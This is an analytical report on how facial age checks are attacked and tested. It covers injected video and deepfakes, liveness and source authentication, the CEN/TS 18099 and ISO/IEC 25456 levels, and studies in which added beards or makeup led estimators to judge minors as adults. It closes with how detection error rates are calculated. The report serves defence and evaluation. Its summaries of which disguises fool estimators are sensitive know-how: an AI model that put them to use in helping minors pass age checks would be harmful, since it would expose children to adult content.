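Random challenges work against injected videos prepared in advance, just as they do against replays. The ISO/IEC draft recommends that the server choose the challenge and encrypt it on the way to the device, so that nobody can read it early or replace it with an easier one. The draft also suggests having more than a hundred possible sequences.

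The system can also issue challenges that don't involve the visitor, such as making the camera change its focus and checking whether the image changes accordingly. Shining coloured light from the screen works on a similar principle. Apps can usually control a camera in more detail than websites can, so these tests are easier to build into apps.

Live face replacement is the main difficulty, because the inserted face moves with the visitor's own. George Billinge, a spokesperson for an age assurance research project called DefAI, says in Biometric Update's *DefAI Project aims to give age assurance its own dedicated deepfake detection* that liveness detection "may not work on such attacks at all" if they are generated in real time. This could be true of a check that only confirms the movement. In the small experiment by Firc and colleagues, however, prompted actions made replaced faces easier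 to detect. A challenge can therefore be useful even when the forged face shows the requested action, provided that another program examines the resulting images.

### Classifiers for generated faces

These programs look for evidence that software made or changed the face. They may respond to an edge where an inserted face meets the real forehead, to blur around the mouth, or to statistical patterns too faint for a person to notice. They work on any device and with either route of attack, which is their main advantage.

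*Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* divides existing detectors into data-based, artefact-based and identity-based ones. Identity-based detectors recognise a fake by comparing the video with how the real person looks or moves, so they are of little use in an age check, where the visitor does not claim to be anyone in particular.

The paper's own method avoids this problem by comparing a face with itself. A real face's appearance varies within a normal range as the person moves and speaks during a video. The researchers found that this variation could be abnormally large or small in videos with a replaced face. An age check could apply the same idea to a visitor it has never seen. But it would need a video, and an ageing filter that alters the visitor's own face consistently might leave the variation within the normal range.

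Classifiers usually struggle with fakes made by unfamiliar software, because they learn from the output of existing programs and newer programs leave different flaws. The clearest example is the CLIP model mentioned earlier, which was nearly perfect on familiar deepfakes but little better than guessing on an unfamiliar dataset.

### One detector for physical and digital attacks

Developers have traditionally built separate detectors for physical attacks and digital alterations. Running both increases wrongful rejections. If each rejects 5% of honest visitors and their errors are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. A joint detector could avoid some of these rejections and would not require knowing the type of attack in advance.

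Early datasets of both physical and digital attacks combined existing collections, which let a network tell real from fake from differences in the people or cameras. To prevent this, UniAttackData includes every type of attack for each person. According to *Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025), it contains 28,706 videos of 1,800 people from three ethnic groups. The attacks include prints, replays and 12 digital methods, six that edit the face and six that add small changes calculated to mislead a network. One of its standard tests withholds either all the physical or all the digital attacks from training, which is a reasonable approximation of facing a new kind of attack.

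*Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a successor dataset, UniAttackDataPlus, which adds modern forgeries because the digital attacks in earlier collections were out of date. The paper also describes a joint benchmark that combines facial appearance with the pulse signal in the skin. This combination could help detect forgeries that look convincing but have no regular pulse, although short selfie videos would be as much of a problem as they are with masks.

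The competition result of Balykin and colleagues, described earlier, is more encouraging. They trained their detector only on digital alterations, so the result is probably better evidence about deepfakes than about prints. The detector is also small enough to run in real time. But the competition's hidden test may well contain images made with much the same programs as the training set, so the result does not show that the detector can recognise unfamiliar deepfakes, on which the CLIP model failed. None of these results is specific to ageing filters, which change less of the image than face replacement does and may be harder to recognise.

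### Yoti's case for trusting the source

Yoti, a British age-check company, argued at an industry summit in April 2026 that age checks should focus on where an image comes from. Its chief executive, Robin Tombs, said that any digitally literate teenager can now work out how to stage a simple injection attack, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a threat to age assurance*. According to the article, authenticating the source may soon be the only reliable way to know that a face belongs to a real person as generated faces improve.

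A better deepfake program produces fewer flaws for a classifier to find, but it doesn't help an attacker forge a signature. Classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar deepfakes, which supports Yoti's scepticism about relying on the image alone. The US Department of Homeland Security, which doesn't sell age checks, has also looked for ways to authenticate live video. Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks seeks solution to secure live video streams* quotes the department's concern that common meeting platforms let a participant substitute the camera's video without the others knowing.

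The opposing case is that a classifier can examine every image a service receives, including a deepfake shown on a screen to an unmodified camera. Developers can also retrain it without changing the visitor's device. Signed capture requires a camera that can sign its images, which most consumer cameras cannot do, and the public error rates for detecting altered sources without signatures are high.

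Yoti has a commercial interest in its position because it sells a secure image capture system, which it runs alongside separate tests of age and liveness. Vendors of deepfake classifiers have an equal interest in the opposite conclusion. Yoti says that beating the capture system and both tests is "Not impossible" but would take significant resources, time and expertise. That is compatible with the remark about teenagers if the remark was about checks with weaker protection, but Yoti's account includes no error rates to judge the difference by.

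NIST's countermeasures for injected images include authenticated sensors and channels, as well as analysis of incoming files for signs of forgery. The ISO/IEC draft likewise recommends that systems defend against both the route of the attack and the material it carries, but it permits them to have only one kind of defence.

Combining a source detector with a classifier is probably right, but it wrongly rejects more honest visitors. If the source detector misses 10% of attacks and the classifier misses 20%, together they would miss only 2% if their mistakes were independent. They probably are not, since an attacker skilled enough to disguise the source may also have a better deepfake. A source detector that rejects 14.6% of honest visitors and a classifier that rejects 5% would together reject about 19%. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches on the same attacks against an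 age check, so their relative value is still debatable.

### What CEN/TS 18099 tests

In November 2024, CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, published *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the first technical specification for testing injection attack detection. It excludes presentation attacks, which have their own standards. According to iTeh Standards' copy of the final draft, it also excludes any evaluation of how well a product implements cryptographic protection, such as a secure chip. A test can therefore leave out the quality of the component that authenticated capture depends on.

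The international draft builds on the European document and gives the levels in detail. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), the proposal that started the international project, has the same minimum requirements:

| Level | Kinds of injected material | Injection methods | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Basic | None required | None required | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory |
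| 2, Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| 3, High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

At the two upper levels, the laboratory tries to get an injected face accepted. If it succeeds and can repeat the attack, it scores the attack's difficulty. The score depends on the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment the attacker needs, on access to the product and to the victim's biometric data, and on whether anyone is supervising. A score of 40 or more counts as High, and lower scores fall into easier classes. The product fails if any successful attack is rated at or below the level of the test.

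The laboratory must also run at least 300 genuine transactions. The share wrongly rejected must match the developer's declared rate, and the draft recommends a maximum of 15%. The source detector of Kurmankhojayev and colleagues would just meet that limit at its most lenient setting, where it missed a tenth of the attacks.

The scoring assumes that the attacker wants to impersonate a particular person, which can make it unsuitable for age checks. For example, an attack might score 42 points, including 8 because it requires several good recordings of the victim. That counts as High, so a product that failed to detect the attack could still pass at the Substantial level. For an age check, any adult's recordings would do, so the score would drop to 34 and the product ought to fail. This difference will rarely arise, because the draft already treats ordinary photographs of a face as easy to obtain,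 but a laboratory testing an age check should still rescore the attack.

### The state of ISO/IEC 25456

The planned international standard is ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which ISO's catalogue still lists as a working draft. The comment period on the first version ended in June 2025. Injection concerns both biometrics and computer security, so ISO set up a joint group of experts from the two fields, as Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* explains. In July 2026, the group was discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would have to try.

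Publication is planned for 2027, but laboratories are already testing to the European specification. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that another large laboratory began doing so in June, up to Level 3. A separate project, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, will cover how to test deepfake detectors and report the results.

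The people writing these documents often have a stake in them. Carta presented the European draft to industry experts, and the ballot text names him as the proposed leader of the international project. His laboratory sells tests based on the European specification. This is normal in technical standards because companies have much of the expertise, but it is a reason to want independent studies of how well the tests predict attacks on systems in use.

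### What a certificate establishes

A Level 2 or 3 certificate shows that a laboratory spent weeks trying to inject material into a particular product and found no repeatable attack at or below the certified level. It also shows that the product did not block attacks by rejecting nearly everyone. A Level 1 certificate may involve no attacks, so a claim of compliance with CEN/TS 18099 means little unless it states the level.

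Two certificates with the same level number may refer to different tests. The Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), a British body that certifies age checks, offers its own tests based on the European specification. ACCS's *Injection Attack Detection (IAD) Testing & Certification* describes Level 1 as replayed video, Level 2 as deepfakes and Level 3 as custom-made attacks. The ISO/IEC drafts instead distinguish levels by the number of attacks, the time spent and the difficulty of attacks that the product must resist.

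No certificate of this kind gives an attack success rate. The laboratory reports whether it found a weakness, and the draft requires a percentage only for wrongful rejections. If two products both pass, a buyer cannot tell which is stronger, or how either would respond to a deepfake program released after the test.

A pass may not show that the product can recognise a deepfake, because under the draft a laboratory need not prepare deepfakes if it cannot get any injection method to work in the time allowed. The British vendor iProov (2025) says that the laboratory could not establish any injection method in iProov's own European test. Its *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* adds that the product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of testing and wrongly rejected 1.3% of users. The failed injections are strong evidence that the product protects the source, but by themselves they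 do not show whether it would recognise a deepfake that reached the server by a route the laboratory had not found.

Each certificate also applies to only one product on one kind of device. The first at the High level, in August 2025, was for a software kit for Android apps, according to Biometric Update's *Keyless' High-level biometric IAD test by CLR Labs first in deepfake protection*. Such a certificate does not cover the same company's check in a laptop browser, or the age estimator.

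Few companies had passed by October 2026, when Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, described providers with confirmed compliance as an exclusive group. The number will probably grow, because European rules require certain identity-proofing providers to complete presentation and injection tests by the end of 2026 (Singal, 2026, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*). These rules cover identity proofing, so they do not in themselves require a site that only estimates age to have its check tested.

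### Project DefAI

Project DefAI set out to study these attacks specifically for age checks. The Age Verification Providers Association's page *Project DefAI* says the project aimed to investigate presentation and injection attacks, possible defences, and the tests and standards the industry would need. According to the association, when the project began, nobody had deepfakes or injected videos suitable for testing age checks independently.

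The British and Swiss innovation agencies, Innovate UK and Innosuisse, funded the project. *SENTINEL-UK*, the project record published by the Swiss research institute Idiap, gives the project's dates as December 2023 to September 2025. The Swiss company Privately, which sells age estimation, led the work and planned to add the resulting defences to its product. Idiap provided the research, ACCS was to evaluate the defences, and the trade association was to write a report on good practice. Every partner except Idiap sold age checks, certified them or represented companies that sold them.

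The association has kept its report confidential and offers it only to age assurance providers who ask for it. No public error rates for the defences appear to exist. The closest public result may be the 2024 replay experiment, because Pavel Korshunov, who led it, was also one of the Idiap researchers on the project. That experiment did not cover deepfakes or injection.

There are good reasons to withhold details that would help someone repeat an attack, but they do not apply to overall error rates, such as the share of face replacements a detector missed or the share of honest teenagers it rejected. Regulators and the services that buy age checks need those figures, but neither group currently qualifies to receive the report.

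## Makeup, drawn facial hair and other changes to a live face

Makeup, false or drawn facial hair, dyed hair and painted wrinkles can change how old a face looks without replacing it, so a liveness check should still pass the wearer. Two 2026 studies found that age estimators judged many minors old enough after simulated changes of this kind, most often when a beard was added. Both studies used edited photographs, and neither tested real cosmetics or included presentation attack detection. Each of the possible defences can turn away people with ordinary beards or makeup.

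### What a liveness check can establish

The detectors described so far check whether the face is a copy or someone has replaced the camera's data. A teenager with painted wrinkles still has a pulse, and her nose is still nearer the camera than her ears. She can turn her head when asked, her skin reflects coloured light in the right order, and a certified camera would sign her picture. *X-rated Compliance Theater* lists the controls that providers commonly add to selfie checks: liveness tests, screen detection, coloured light, spoken prompts with a check of lip movements, and checks for signs of tampering with the device. None of these controls checks for altered signs of age.

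Makeup leaves physical traces, because pigment hides pores and reflects light differently from bare skin. Everyday foundation leaves the same traces, so a detector that relies on them cannot tell an attack from ordinary makeup.

### The dispute over intent

These changes can be treated as attacks because the ISO/IEC definition depends on the goal of the presentation. A 16-year-old who paints on wrinkles to enter an adult site has the same goal as one who holds up a photograph, and the result is the same if it works. Chris Allgrove, co-founder of the testing company Ingenium Biometrics Laboratory, made this argument at an industry workshop in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*, he said that someone who applies makeup to look older presents a spoof attack but also a live face, so liveness algorithms will inevitably fail in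 most age estimation scenarios. "Most" seems too strong, since liveness tests still stop pictures, but he is right about makeup.

Guest and colleagues list makeup, hairstyles and facial hair alongside photographs and masks as matters for PAD, but add that such changes to appearance are "very often" just lifestyle choices. Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020) make the same argument about face recognition in *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*. They argue that wearing makeup must not in itself count as an attack, because many women wear it daily. They contrast makeup with prints and silicone masks, which hardly anyone presents to a camera innocently.

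Makeup is weak evidence that a visitor intends to deceive an age check. Suppose that one visitor in 100 is a minor wearing makeup to look older, and that 40% of the other 99 also wear makeup. There would be about 40 innocent wearers for each attacker, so a visitor in makeup would have about a 2.5% chance of being an attacker. These figures are invented, but with any plausible figures, makeup would be weaker evidence of an attack than a sheet of paper held up to the camera.

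A false beard is less ambiguous, because few people wear one out of habit and software might learn to tell it from real hair. Dyed hair and foundation can look the same whether people wear them out of habit or to deceive the software. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking some volunteers to make themselves look older and photographing others in their usual makeup. Nobody seems to have published such a test of age estimators, and the two main studies simulated the changes instead.

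### Beards, grey hair, makeup and wrinkles on 329 faces

In *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026) took 329 photographs of people aged 10 to 21, 168 of them under 18, from eight public datasets. To avoid experimenting on real minors, they used an image-editing model to add a beard, grey hair, makeup or wrinkles to each picture, and also combined these edits. They gave the original and edited pictures to eight age estimators. Five were specialised networks, and three were general AI models that were asked how old the person looked.

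Their main measure, the attack conversion rate, is the share of "minor" decisions that a change turns into "adult" decisions:

conversion rate = (images estimated under 18 before the change and at 18 or over after it) ÷ (images estimated under 18 before the change) × 100%

In the test of all four changes together, for example, one estimator put 41 of the original images under 18. After editing, 34 of the 41 had estimates of 18 or over, a conversion rate of 34/41 = 83%. These are the results across the eight estimators:

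| Change | Average shift in estimated age | Average conversion rate | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | +3.6 years | 47% | 28% and 69% |
| Grey hair | +2.1 years | 23% | 13% and 33% |
| Makeup | almost zero | 37% | 29% and 49% |
| Wrinkles | +1.5 years | 27% | 19% and 34% |
| All four | +7.7 years | 69% | 59% and 83% |

Beards changed 57% of the specialised networks' decisions from "minor" to "adult", and 31% of the general models', while grey hair had more effect on the general models. People aged 15 to 17 were the most likely to cross the threshold of 18. Children aged 10 to 12 rarely crossed it with a single change because their estimates started further below it.

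### How much of this is a real effect

The conversion rate excludes minors whom the estimator already classified as adults without a disguise. One estimator classified only 57 of the 329 original images as under 18, although 168 of the people were minors, so it must have passed at least 111 of the undisguised minors (66%). The 57 images may also include some adults, since the formula does not use true age.

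Shen and colleagues are wrong to call the conversion rate "population-agnostic" and consider it comparable across studies with different mixes of ages, because it depends on how close the original estimates are to 18. Suppose a beard adds 3.6 years to every estimate an estimator makes. Everyone first estimated at 17 would move to 20.6, a conversion rate of 100%, but everyone first estimated at 13 would move to 16.6, a rate of zero.

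The makeup result is the most doubtful. Makeup converted 37% of "minor" decisions but raised the average estimate by only 0.05 years. Shen and colleagues report that 74% of the estimates moved by three years or less and that 11% jumped upwards, by 5.9 years on average. Those jumps alone would raise the overall average by 0.11 × 5.9 = 0.65 years, so the remaining estimates must have fallen enough on average to cancel nearly all of that increase.

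Random variation could produce this pattern. An editing model redraws parts of the picture, and even a trivial change to the pixels can alter an age estimate. Suppose redrawing changed estimates at random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2.7 years. About 73% of the changes would then be three years or less, close to the share observed for makeup. The chance of crossing the threshold would be:

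| Estimate before editing | Chance that random variation takes it to 18 or over |
|---|---|
| 17 | 36% |
| 16 | 23% |
| 15 | 13% |
| 14 | 7% |

On this model, randomness could explain much of the 37%, but probably not all of it unless most of the original estimates were very close to 18. Shen and colleagues instead conclude that makeup selectively pushes borderline cases over the threshold, because the estimates that jumped had started at 15.9 on average. But looking only at images first estimated under 18 favours upward movement, because some of those estimates were low by chance and a second estimate of the same face would tend to be higher.

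A simple control would be to count how many estimates fall from 18 or over to below 18 after makeup is applied. The random variation in the table would also take 36% of images first estimated at 19 below 18. If makeup raised the estimates for borderline faces, the share falling below 18 should be far smaller than that. Shen and colleagues do not report how many estimates fell below 18.

Even a large number of reverse flips would not prove that noise caused them, because makeup may make some people look younger. Human observers tend to judge faces with darker lips and eyebrows as younger. The study also lacks the control needed to separate these two explanations, in which the editing model would redraw each face without adding anything.

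The beard result is more reliable because an average rise of 3.6 years is hard to attribute to noise, but some of the 47% may still come from redrawing.

The editing model also refused some requests, mostly for pictures of minors. These refusals removed 43 images from the test of all four changes, and 81% of those images showed people under 18. Shen and colleagues suggest that the true conversion rates could be higher as a result. But if the model refused the youngest-looking faces most often, the missing images were probably the hardest to convert, and the true rates could equally be lower.

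The largest gap is between an edited image file and a live face at a camera. Real cosmetics smudge, look different in different light and depend on the skill of the person applying them, and a false beard can look implausible on a 13-year-old. There is some evidence that real makeup affects age estimates. Shen and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Chen, Dantcheva and Ross in which real and digitally added makeup raised the mean absolute error (MAE) by up to 5.84 years, though a higher MAE does not show whether people looked older or younger. The 2026 study also used a threshold of 18 with no buffer and had no PAD, so its figures are conversion rates for estimators alone, not success rates against complete age checks.

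### Drawn stubble and a threshold of 13

In July 2026, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos published *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*. They tested seven models on children's faces from three datasets, using an age threshold of 13, the usual minimum for social media. Most of the children were 12 or younger, and all those in one dataset were between 3 and 9.

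Ordinary graphics software located the eyes, mouth and jaw in each photograph and drew stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick in the right place. The drawings look crude, but the rest of the picture stays the same because no editing model redraws the face. This removes the main doubt about the earlier study.

Before any change, the models correctly classified an average of 87.9% of the children as under 13. With stubble, the figure fell to 71.2%. Stubble reversed an average of 20.8% of the correct "under 13" decisions (the flip rate), and for one model the rate reached 61%. The least affected model had flip rates between 0.2% and 7.3%, depending on the dataset.

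Reports of both accuracy and flip rates make it possible to calculate how many decisions moved the other way, which is the control missing from the study by Shen and colleagues. For every 100 children, averaged over models and datasets:

| Change | Newly judged 13 or over | Newly judged under 13 | Net loss of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubble | 17.5 | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| Lipstick | 8.1 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
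| Eye makeup | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Moustache | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Stubble and lipstick clearly made children look older to the models. Eye makeup and the drawn moustache changed almost as many decisions in one direction as in the other, so they gave little net advantage. This makes it more likely that many of the decisions changed by makeup in the study by Shen and colleagues would also have cancelled out. These results are averages, though, and the effects varied between models. For one model and dataset, eye makeup cut the share of correct decisions by 15 percentage points.

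Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with an image generator that produced more lifelike changes. The flip rate rose from 2.5% to 15.7% for the moustache, which features in news reports of children passing age checks, and from 20.8% to 36.3% for the beard. It fell slightly for lipstick, from 9.9% to 8.8%. Realism probably explains much of the increase, but the generator may also have altered the surrounding skin, so this test has some of the same uncertainty as the earlier study.

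### Differences by sex and race

Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four changes, and the rates also varied by race. These are averages over the seven models on one dataset, FairFace, using its racial categories:

| Group | Stubble | Lipstick | Eye makeup | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 19.2% | 10.2% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Boys | 17.9% | 7.8% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Indian | 24.0% | 10.1% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
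| Black | 23.7% | 11.4% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Latino | 17.9% | 9.2% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| White | 17.7% | 10.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.2% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 13.9% | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

The researchers give no margins of error for these groups, and the small gap between girls and boys for stubble could be due to chance. The ten-point gap between Indian and East Asian children is less likely to be due to chance, but it could arise even if stubble raised the models' age estimates equally for both groups. If the estimates for Indian children were already closer to 13, the same increase would put more of those children over the threshold.

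### Detecting the alteration

One possible defence is to train a detector to recognise makeup that imitates ageing. *Detection of Age-Induced Makeup Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Kotwal, Mostaani and Marcel, 2019) did this for face recognition, where people might age themselves to avoid being recognised. The makeup reduced a recognition system's median match score by 14%. The detector combined shape and texture information from several layers of a neural network and classified 93% of the recordings correctly.

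Idiap's *AIM (Age Induced Makeup) Dataset* (2019) contains 216 videos of 20 people in makeup and 240 videos of 72 people without it. Professional artists painted wrinkles on the 20 people and coloured their eyebrows, without using prosthetics. Because nobody in the bona fide group wore makeup, a detector could do well by learning to recognise makeup in general. Rathgeb and colleagues suspected that one detector had done this, since it also did well on collections of ordinary beauty makeup.

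They therefore compared each new picture with a trusted earlier photograph of the person the visitor claimed to be. They tested makeup that imitates another person, and some of the bona fide faces wore makeup too. With the earlier photograph, the equal error rate was 0.7%. This is the error rate when the detector is set to miss the same share of attacks as the share of bona fide faces it wrongly rejects. A detector using only the new picture, as a selfie age check must, had an equal error rate of 38.8%, not far from random guessing.

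The makeup artist's skill also matters. For *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited*, Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues (2021) collected images of everyday makeup and of skilled artists imitating other people. Set to accept one stranger in 1,000, two recognition systems failed to match only about 1% of the everyday images to the right person, but accepted nearly 70% of the skilled imitations. Some artists successfully imitated people of a very different age. Success rates were much lower in earlier collections, so tests with unskilled makeup can underestimate what skilled makeup can achieve, although few teenagers have a professional's skill.

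Single-image detection has improved since then. *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (Taraghi, Aghaei and Moghaddam, 2026) divides the face into seven regions, such as the forehead and each cheek, and analyses each with its own small network. Another network processes the whole face and determines how much weight each region gets. This suits makeup disguises, which may change the mouth in one picture and the eyes in the next.

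They tested the detector on 853 images of disguised people, some of whom wore latex or silicone pieces, and 719 images of undisguised people. It missed 6.8% of the disguises and wrongly rejected 11.1% of the undisguised faces. An older detector had error rates of about 14% on both. But many of the disguise images came from makeup artists' Instagram pages, while the undisguised images came from more varied sources, including collections of celebrity photographs, so some of the detector's success may depend on differences in photographic style. Blurred and badly lit images caused more errors, which is a concern for selfies.

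An age check that refused everyone this detector flagged would turn away many honest adults. If 1,000 of 100,000 visitors wore a disguise, at the published error rates it would stop 932 of them and wrongly refuse 10,989 of the other 99,000, or about 12 honest visitors for every attacker stopped. Those wrongly refused would probably include many adults in heavy everyday makeup, most of them women, and people who cover scars or skin conditions.

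### Training the estimator to resist altered cues

Developers can also train the age estimator to be less affected by makeup and beards instead of detecting them. Sarridis and colleagues tried this by keeping each model's existing features and training only a small classifier to decide from those features whether a person was old enough. The training data included some children's faces with drawn stubble, moustaches or makeup.

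Ordinary training worked better as the share of altered images grew, but a method called BPA needed far fewer of them. BPA sorts the training images into clusters and gives more weight to the clusters that ordinary training tends to neglect. The table shows results for the model that stubble had affected most. Each figure is the share of children the model correctly judged under age when their faces had whichever of the four changes caused the most errors.

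| Altered images as a share of under-age training images | Ordinary training | BPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.2% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 73.9% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 81.4% | 92.3% |

With 1% altered images, BPA was between 89.2% and 95.6% on all seven models, and flip rates for stubble fell to between 0.7% and 5.8%. This is a large improvement for so little extra data, and it suggests that the models' existing features contain enough information to tell a child with stubble from an adult.

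However, the researchers altered only the under-age faces, so every training face with drawn stubble belonged to a child. A classifier could have learned that drawn stubble means "under age", and it would then do very well in this test, which used the same drawing software and included only children. Nobody measured how often the retrained models would refuse a bearded man or a 15-year-old in lipstick. Developers could make the same changes to older faces during training, then test the models on people with real beards and makeup.

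Even careful training to ignore these cues would discard some real evidence of age. A full beard, for example, is much more common at 30 than at 15. An estimator might put a young-looking 27-year-old at 26 if it uses his beard as evidence and at 23 if it does not. A service that requires an estimate of at least 25 would admit him in the first case and refuse him or ask for a document in the second. The people most at risk of wrongful refusal are thus young-looking adults whose beard or grey hair is the clearest sign of their age. Ignoring eye makeup should lose less information, since makeup seems to provide little reliable evidence of age.

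### Sending doubtful cases to another check

A service can also send visitors it is unsure about to a second check, such as a document scan, where makeup is much less useful. Deciding whom to send is difficult because a minor with a successful disguise, like one with a convincing photograph, passes the first check.

According to Biometric Update, Christopher Gaul of the face recognition company Cognitec argues that an age check should use the probability that a person is under age instead of the estimated age. This may help with disguised faces. Suppose a false beard on a childlike face leads an estimator to give a probability of 0.4 to age 15 and 0.6 to age 32. The estimate is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 32 = 25.2, which passes a threshold of 25 despite a 40% probability that the visitor is 15. A rule based on that probability would send the visitor to the second check. It is untested whether real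 estimators divide the probability this way for disguised faces, and one that gave nearly all of it to adult ages would still let the minor in.

A makeup detector could also trigger the second check, which would make its mistakes less serious. If nine in ten wrongly flagged adults could complete the check, a service using Taraghi and colleagues' detector would refuse 1.1% of honest adults instead of 11.1%. The nine in ten is an assumption, but using a detector this way seems more defensible than refusing everyone it flags. If the age estimator were also trained on altered faces of all ages, the service would not need to decide why anyone was wearing makeup.

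The people wrongly refused would then be those who cannot or will not complete the second check. Some adults have no passport, driving licence or credit card, and others do not want to give one to an adult site. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates age estimation as more inclusive than verification partly for this reason. The problem is worse at a threshold of 13, because a 14-year-old who is entitled to use a service may have no document to prove their age.

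Unequal error rates could also create legal problems. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports consistently higher age estimation errors for female faces and says the Equality Act may apply if the technology works less well for some groups. A service that sent everyone in makeup to a document check would add another burden, mainly on women, even if it eventually admitted every adult.

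## How the error rates of attack detection are measured

Published error rates for attack detection range from zero to more than 50%, partly because testers differ in how they choose attacks, set the threshold and average the results. ISO/IEC 30107-3, part of the PAD standard, defines the main rates. It covers methods of testing and reporting but not the security of a system as a whole (ISO/IEC, 2023).

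### The two rates and the threshold

Suppose a tester presents N attacks of one type to a detector. R is 1 for each attack that the detector classifies as an attack and 0 for each one it accepts:

APCER = 1 − (1/N) × ΣR

For M bona fide presentations, R is again 1 when the verdict is "attack":

BPCER = (1/M) × ΣR

A detector that catches 147 of 150 printed photographs has an APCER of 1 − 147/150 = 2% for prints. If it also flags 5 of 50 live faces, its BPCER is 10%.

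Most detectors produce a score, which software compares with a threshold. In NIST's evaluation of PAD software, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, used scores from −1 (certainly bona fide) to +1 (certainly an attack). Take five live faces that score −0.9, −0.8, −0.6, −0.3 and 0.2, and five attacks that score −0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. If every score at or above the threshold counts as an attack, the rates are:

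| Threshold | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 40% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% |

The detector is the same in all three rows, so either rate means little without the other. Testers usually fix one and report the other. Ngan and colleagues report the APCER at a BPCER of 1%, which suits services that cannot turn away many honest people, and the BPCER at an APCER of 1%, which suits services where fraud is expensive. Rathgeb and colleagues follow a suggestion in the standard and report the BPCER at APCERs of 10% and 5%. A fairly high BPCER is acceptable in an age check with a good fallback, because a wrongly flagged adult can still prove their age another way.

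Results also depend on how the tester counts images that a detector fails to process. The standard has separate non-response rates for these, but Ngan and colleagues counted each one as a detected attack. One algorithm could not process 1.6% of the bona fide images, so no useful threshold could reduce its BPCER to 1%. With the BPCER fixed at 1%, its APCER for one type of attack was 100%, and it tied for last place. With the APCER fixed at 1% instead, the same algorithm ranked first of 82 on the same images, with a BPCER of 6.9%.

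### Averaging the two rates

Researchers often combine the two rates into the average classification error rate (ACER), which *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) defines as their mean:

ACER = (APCER + BPCER) / 2

This is convenient for ranking detectors, but it hides which error a detector makes. Imagine 10,000 visitors to an age check, 100 of whom are attackers:

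| | APCER | BPCER | ACER | Attackers accepted | Honest visitors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 2% | 18% | 10% | 2 | 1,782 |
| Detector B | 18% | 2% | 10% | 18 | 198 |

A site might reasonably prefer either one, but the ACER doesn't help it choose. Surprising results are also hard to explain when only the average is published, as in the 2024 replay test on age-check images.

### The worst type of attack

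Pooling different attacks into one rate causes a similar problem. Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts with each of three instruments:

| Instrument | Attempts | Accepted | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Screen replay | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Mask | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| All attempts pooled | 450 | 18 | 4% |

The pooled 4% is the success rate of an attacker who picks an instrument at random. An attacker who knows that masks work best will use one and succeed 10% of the time. The pooled rate also depends on the mix of attacks. If the laboratory added 600 prints and the detector caught them all, the pooled rate would fall to 18/1,050 = 1.7%, although the product would be no safer.

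*Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* notes that the standard requires testers to treat each type of attack separately. The standard also includes the APCER at a given attack potential, according to the list of abbreviations reproduced by the Czech standards site nlfnorm.cz. Attack potential rates the effort an attack takes, and the measure is the highest APCER among all instruments that need no more than that effort. This is sensible for an age check, because a 10% rate for expensive masks matters less to a site worried about 15-year-olds than a 2% rate for pictures on a second phone. Most teenagers will not know in advance which attack works best, but they can find out once someone shares the answer.

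### What 150 attempts can prove

A detector that accepts none of 150 attacks may still have a true APCER above zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 2.0%

The same kind of calculation gives upper limits of 5.1% for the screen replays and 15.0% for the masks in the table above. More attempts reduce the uncertainty only slowly. A laboratory needs about 600 attempts without a miss to show that a rate is below 0.5%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

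Real attempts are rarely independent. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) describes tests in which a laboratory used ten volunteers and made 150 attempts with each type of attack, or about 15 per volunteer. If a mask of one volunteer fails the first time, it will probably fail the next 14 times too. If all 15 attempts always had the same outcome, the laboratory would in effect have made only ten attempts, and the upper limit on the error rate would rise from 2% to 26%. The true limit is somewhere between these two figures.

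### Laboratory test levels

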